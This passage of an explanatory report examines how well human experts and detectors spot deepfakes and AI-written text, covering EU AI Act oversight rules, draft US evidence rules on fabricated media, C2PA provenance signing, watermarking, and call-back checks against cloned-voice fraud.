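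Experts can learn new cues, as four of the five apparently did. An employer therefore needs to retest them whenever a major generator comes out, using files of known origin. It also needs several experts, because the four outvoted the fifth, who failed.

### Synthetic does not mean wrong

Recognising that an output is synthetic is different from judging whether it is correct or safe. An AI-written article can be accurate, a recording cleaned up by AI may contain exactly what the speaker said, and a genuine photograph can carry a false caption. The writing experts judged only who had written each article, so their near-perfect score doesn't show that they would have found factual errors.

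Recognizing AI text and catching its errors also require different knowledge. A reader can identify AI text from overused words without understanding the subject, but needs to know some pharmacology to notice a wrong dose. The relation could even be inverse, because a model that writes natural prose removes the signs of AI authorship without necessarily making fewer mistakes.

Some findings about fakes apply to human oversight of AI in general. Rare errors are easy to miss in any kind of checking, people can be confident without being accurate, and a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the software adds little. These are reasons to test reviewers before relying on them. But the hit rates don't carry over to other tasks, so a super-recognizer's 64% can't be used to estimate how often a doctor would catch a wrong diagnosis by software.

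### Legal requirements in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with this wider kind of oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

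The article requires overseers to be competent and trained but sets no minimum accuracy for them. A police force could therefore give a detector to well-trained officers who rarely notice its mistakes and still appear to comply. A detector that police use to judge whether a recording is genuine would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems for evaluating the reliability of evidence.

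These duties do not apply yet. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the obligations that lawmakers agreed to postpone. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and covers law enforcement systems. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems.

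In the United States, the federal rules of evidence leave authenticity to judges and juries. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three legal scholars argue that this depends on the unstated assumption that people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. The experiments on ordinary viewers and listeners give good reason to doubt that assumption.

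Under current Rule 901, a party only has to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is genuine. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a stricter test for possible deepfakes, Rule 901(c). The challenger would first have to present evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice or scene would not ordinarily be enough at that stage, because a good fake could deceive the witness too.

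Another draft, Rule 707, covers AI output offered without an expert witness, which could include a detector's score. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. Rule 702 already requires human experts to show that their methods are reliable, which could be difficult for a phonetician whose full method has no published error rate for cloned voices.

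Neither draft is close to becoming law. The committee decided in May 2026 not to send Rule 707 out for a new round of comment, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), which is open until 15 February 2027, lists only two evidence rules, 104 and 902. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

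One reason for the delay is that judges have seen few cases. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. Brinsa points out that such a survey misses fakes that nobody questioned. In one Texas case, an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. It isn't known whether AI produced it, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed it.

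### Provenance records and call-backs

Courts and companies can also rely on where a file came from instead of how it looks or sounds. In rough outline, a camera or editing program creates a signed provenance record by calculating a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes. It stores the hash with details such as the time and the device, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, nobody has altered the file since it was signed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the best-known standard for such records.

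Checking a file's signed record of origin doesn't become less accurate as generators improve, because it doesn't involve looking for flaws. But a valid signature doesn't prove that what a photo shows is real, because someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen. A missing record proves very little, since many genuine files never had one and reposting can remove it.

A related approach is to mark AI output. According to the law firm VdA, the EU has postponed until 2 December 2026 its requirement that providers mark generated content. Marks help identify fakes made with compliant companies' tools, but a forger can choose a tool that adds none. Anderson told the rulemakers that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to verify content.

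US rulemakers also seem to be giving more weight to a file's history. The committee's reporter has proposed eight kinds of fact that could support a claim of fabrication, including missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and contradictory evidence. Brinsa notes that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the item itself. He also warns that whoever holds the records of a file's history gains an advantage, which could leave people who lack such records dependent on the companies that keep them.

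An Iowa case shows why courts can't insist on provenance. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes a woman who received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device or established the file's digital history. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the Iowa Supreme Court held that this was enough to admit the video, which a strict requirement for signed records would have excluded. The defendant had pointed to deepfakes in general but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video.

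Call-back checks are simpler. An employee who gets a call from the company's director asking for an urgent payment hangs up and rings the director on a number from the company's own records. The check works however convincing the cloned voice is. If employees forget it on one call in ten, the company is exposed to 10% of cloned calls. By comparison, listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues missed 39% of the clones, even though they knew that some voices were fake.

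The check adds a few minutes to every genuine call, and it fails if a criminal has taken over the director's phone or persuades the employee that there is no time for it. It also works only when there is somebody trustworthy to ring. A newsroom can't verify a leaked recording by calling a politician who has reason to deny it. In that case, a phonetician's analysis could still be useful, alongside a detector's score and what the journalists can find out about who made the recording.
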